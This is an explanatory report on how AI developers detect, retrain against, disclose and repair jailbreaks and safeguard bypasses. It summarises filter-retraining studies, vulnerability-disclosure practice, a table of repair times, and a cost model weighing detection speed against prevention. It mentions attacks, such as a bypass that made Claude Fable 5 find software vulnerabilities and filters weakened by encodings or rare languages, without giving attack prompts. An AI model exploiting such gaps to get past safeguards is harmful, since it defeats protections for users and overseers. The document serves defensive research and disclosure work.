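Before an attack happens, developers have to plan how to undo an AI system's actions. A mail assistant's calendar changes are easy to reverse if the software keeps the earlier entries, and a deleted message can be restored from a backup. A sent email can't be recalled reliably. The developer could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, but this helps only if an automatic alarm goes off within that time. Once bank details have leaked, the user can only warn the bank and watch for fraud.

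The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents may in future keep records that make their actions easier to reverse. There seem to be few published tests of how well operators can revoke an agent's access or undo its work. After a jailbreak, there may be nothing to undo, because closing the account doesn't take back an answer the user has already seen.

### Retraining a filter on a new attack

Grossman's argument that defenders learn from real attacks depends on defenders being able to respond quickly. One way to respond quickly to a new jailbreak is to generate many variants of it and retrain a filter on them.

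*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender can block a family of jailbreaks after seeing one successful example, using six families and three models. From each example, a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations that used the same technique for different harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more imitations helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

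The altered versions came from a fixed test set, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when attackers probe the retrained filter and change their approach again. It also starts from a jailbreak that someone has already noticed.

Filters need this kind of maintenance. Piet and colleagues tested one on jailbreaks and ordinary requests collected during 2023, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Retraining the filter every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with no new human labels. The filter has to recognise most new examples to label them correctly, so this works when attacks change gradually but fails when an attack is completely new. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adapted to new waves of jailbreaks in a median of two training updates, but it took longer on attacks that used an encoding or a less common language, and often ended up with weaker protection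 against them.

By 2026 at least one company, the Chinese security firm Sangfor, was using a similar process on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind a filter Sangfor sells. The system looks for conversations far from anything in the filter's training data and alerts staff when at least 30 of them form a cluster. Staff also collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests and security forums. After a person confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful subject, the harmless examples cover the same subject so that the filter doesn't learn to block every mention of it.

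The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These times seem to be counted from when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the time it went unnoticed. Several of the 15 threats were new subjects to block, such as help with gambling, rather than new attack techniques.

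### Reporting flaws that can't be patched

A company often learns about a new attack from an outsider. In ordinary software, the finder typically tells the vendor privately, waits for a patch and then publishes. For example, when Anthropic reports a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in someone else's software, it aims for a patch or other fix within seven days.

Jailbreaks don't fit this pattern well. OpenAI closed the path around Lockdown Mode on 18 September by correcting a particular fault, but Davies and colleagues say their attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, which no single patch can remove. They told the companies at least six weeks before publishing, and both reproduced the attack but were still working on countermeasures when the paper came out. Waiting for a complete fix could have meant never publishing, so the researchers published without important details.

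AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC and published on 2 September 2025, examines how far the practices for ordinary software can help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, its main recommendations are that developers should define clearly what counts as a successful bypass, deal with weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting public reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that a disclosure programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They leave open how developers should fix the weaknesses, how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

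Anthropic has since proposed a draft five-level scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that could aid cyberattacks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could obtain it. The company can raise the rating if no fix is likely soon, so a flaw that is hard to patch can get more attention.

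Many people who find a flaw in an AI system still have nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. In August 2026, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement, which leaves it unclear whether a finder may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks requires no such agreement and lets finders warn others.

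Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. AI Frontiers disagrees, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this for known families of jailbreaks, but Davies and colleagues' attack is closer to the slow-to-fix problem Google describes. Even when a fix takes a long time, a report lets the company watch for the attack and warn others.

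AI Frontiers proposes that an independent body receive reports, alert every affected company and set a limited period of secrecy. The CERT Coordination Center has played this role for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, though developers don't have to respond to them.

### How long repairs have taken

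Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) documents one repair. Amazon researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also increases the number of harmless coding and debugging requests that get flagged. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

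| Failure | Start of the count | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threats to Sangfor's filter | Staff confirm the threat | Retrained filter | 16 to 24 hours |
| Bypass of Claude Fable 5 | Access suspended, 12 June 2026 | Access restored with a new classifier, 1 July | 19 days |
| Automated search by Davies and colleagues | Companies informed | Countermeasures still in progress at publication | At least 6 weeks |
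| Disguised instructions in Grok | xAI informed, 3 June 2026 | Attack still worked on 19 August | At least 11 weeks |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | Email sent, October 2025 | Only an automated reply, according to the sender | Unknown |

The 19 days include the government's decision to lift the controls, so the technical repair may have been faster. These few cases can't show a typical repair time, particularly because companies have more reason to publish quick repairs than slow ones.

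### When faster detection is worth more than a better filter

A simple estimate of the expected loss from one day's attacks is

L = a × s × c × d

where a is the number of attacks per day, s the share that succeed, c the loss for each day a successful attack goes undetected, and d the number of days to detection. With 200 attacks a day, a 2% success rate, a loss of $500 a day and ten days to detection, the expected loss is

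200 × 0.02 × $500 × 10 = $20,000

Halving an attack's success rate prevents as much harm as halving the time it takes to detect. Monitoring that cuts detection from ten days to two therefore prevents more harm than a filter that halves the success rate.

This changes if some of the damage happens at once. Adding an immediate loss b for each successful attack gives

L = a × s × (b + c × d)

| Change | No immediate loss | Immediate loss of $20,000 |
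|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Success rate cut from 2% to 1% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Detection time cut from 10 days to 2 | $4,000 | $84,000 |

Suppose monitoring cuts the detection time by a fraction f, and a better filter cuts the success rate by a fraction g. The monitoring saves more when

f × c × d / (b + c × d) > g

Faster detection helps most when harm builds up slowly, such as when an attacker reads a mailbox for weeks. Prevention matters more when the harm is immediate, as with a stolen password or instructions for a weapon.

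For a new attack, g may be close to zero because the better filter doesn't detect it. If the attack works 80% of the time and attackers try it 200 times a day, it succeeds 160 times a day until someone fixes the weakness. Cutting the repair time from 90 hours to 24 would reduce the number of successful attacks from 600 to 160.

The average detection time can hide the attacks that matter most. If defenders detect 95% of successful attacks after two days and the other 5% after a year, the average is about 20 days. Detecting the first group instantly would lower the average only to about 18 days, whereas detecting the second group after a month would lower it to about 3.4 days.
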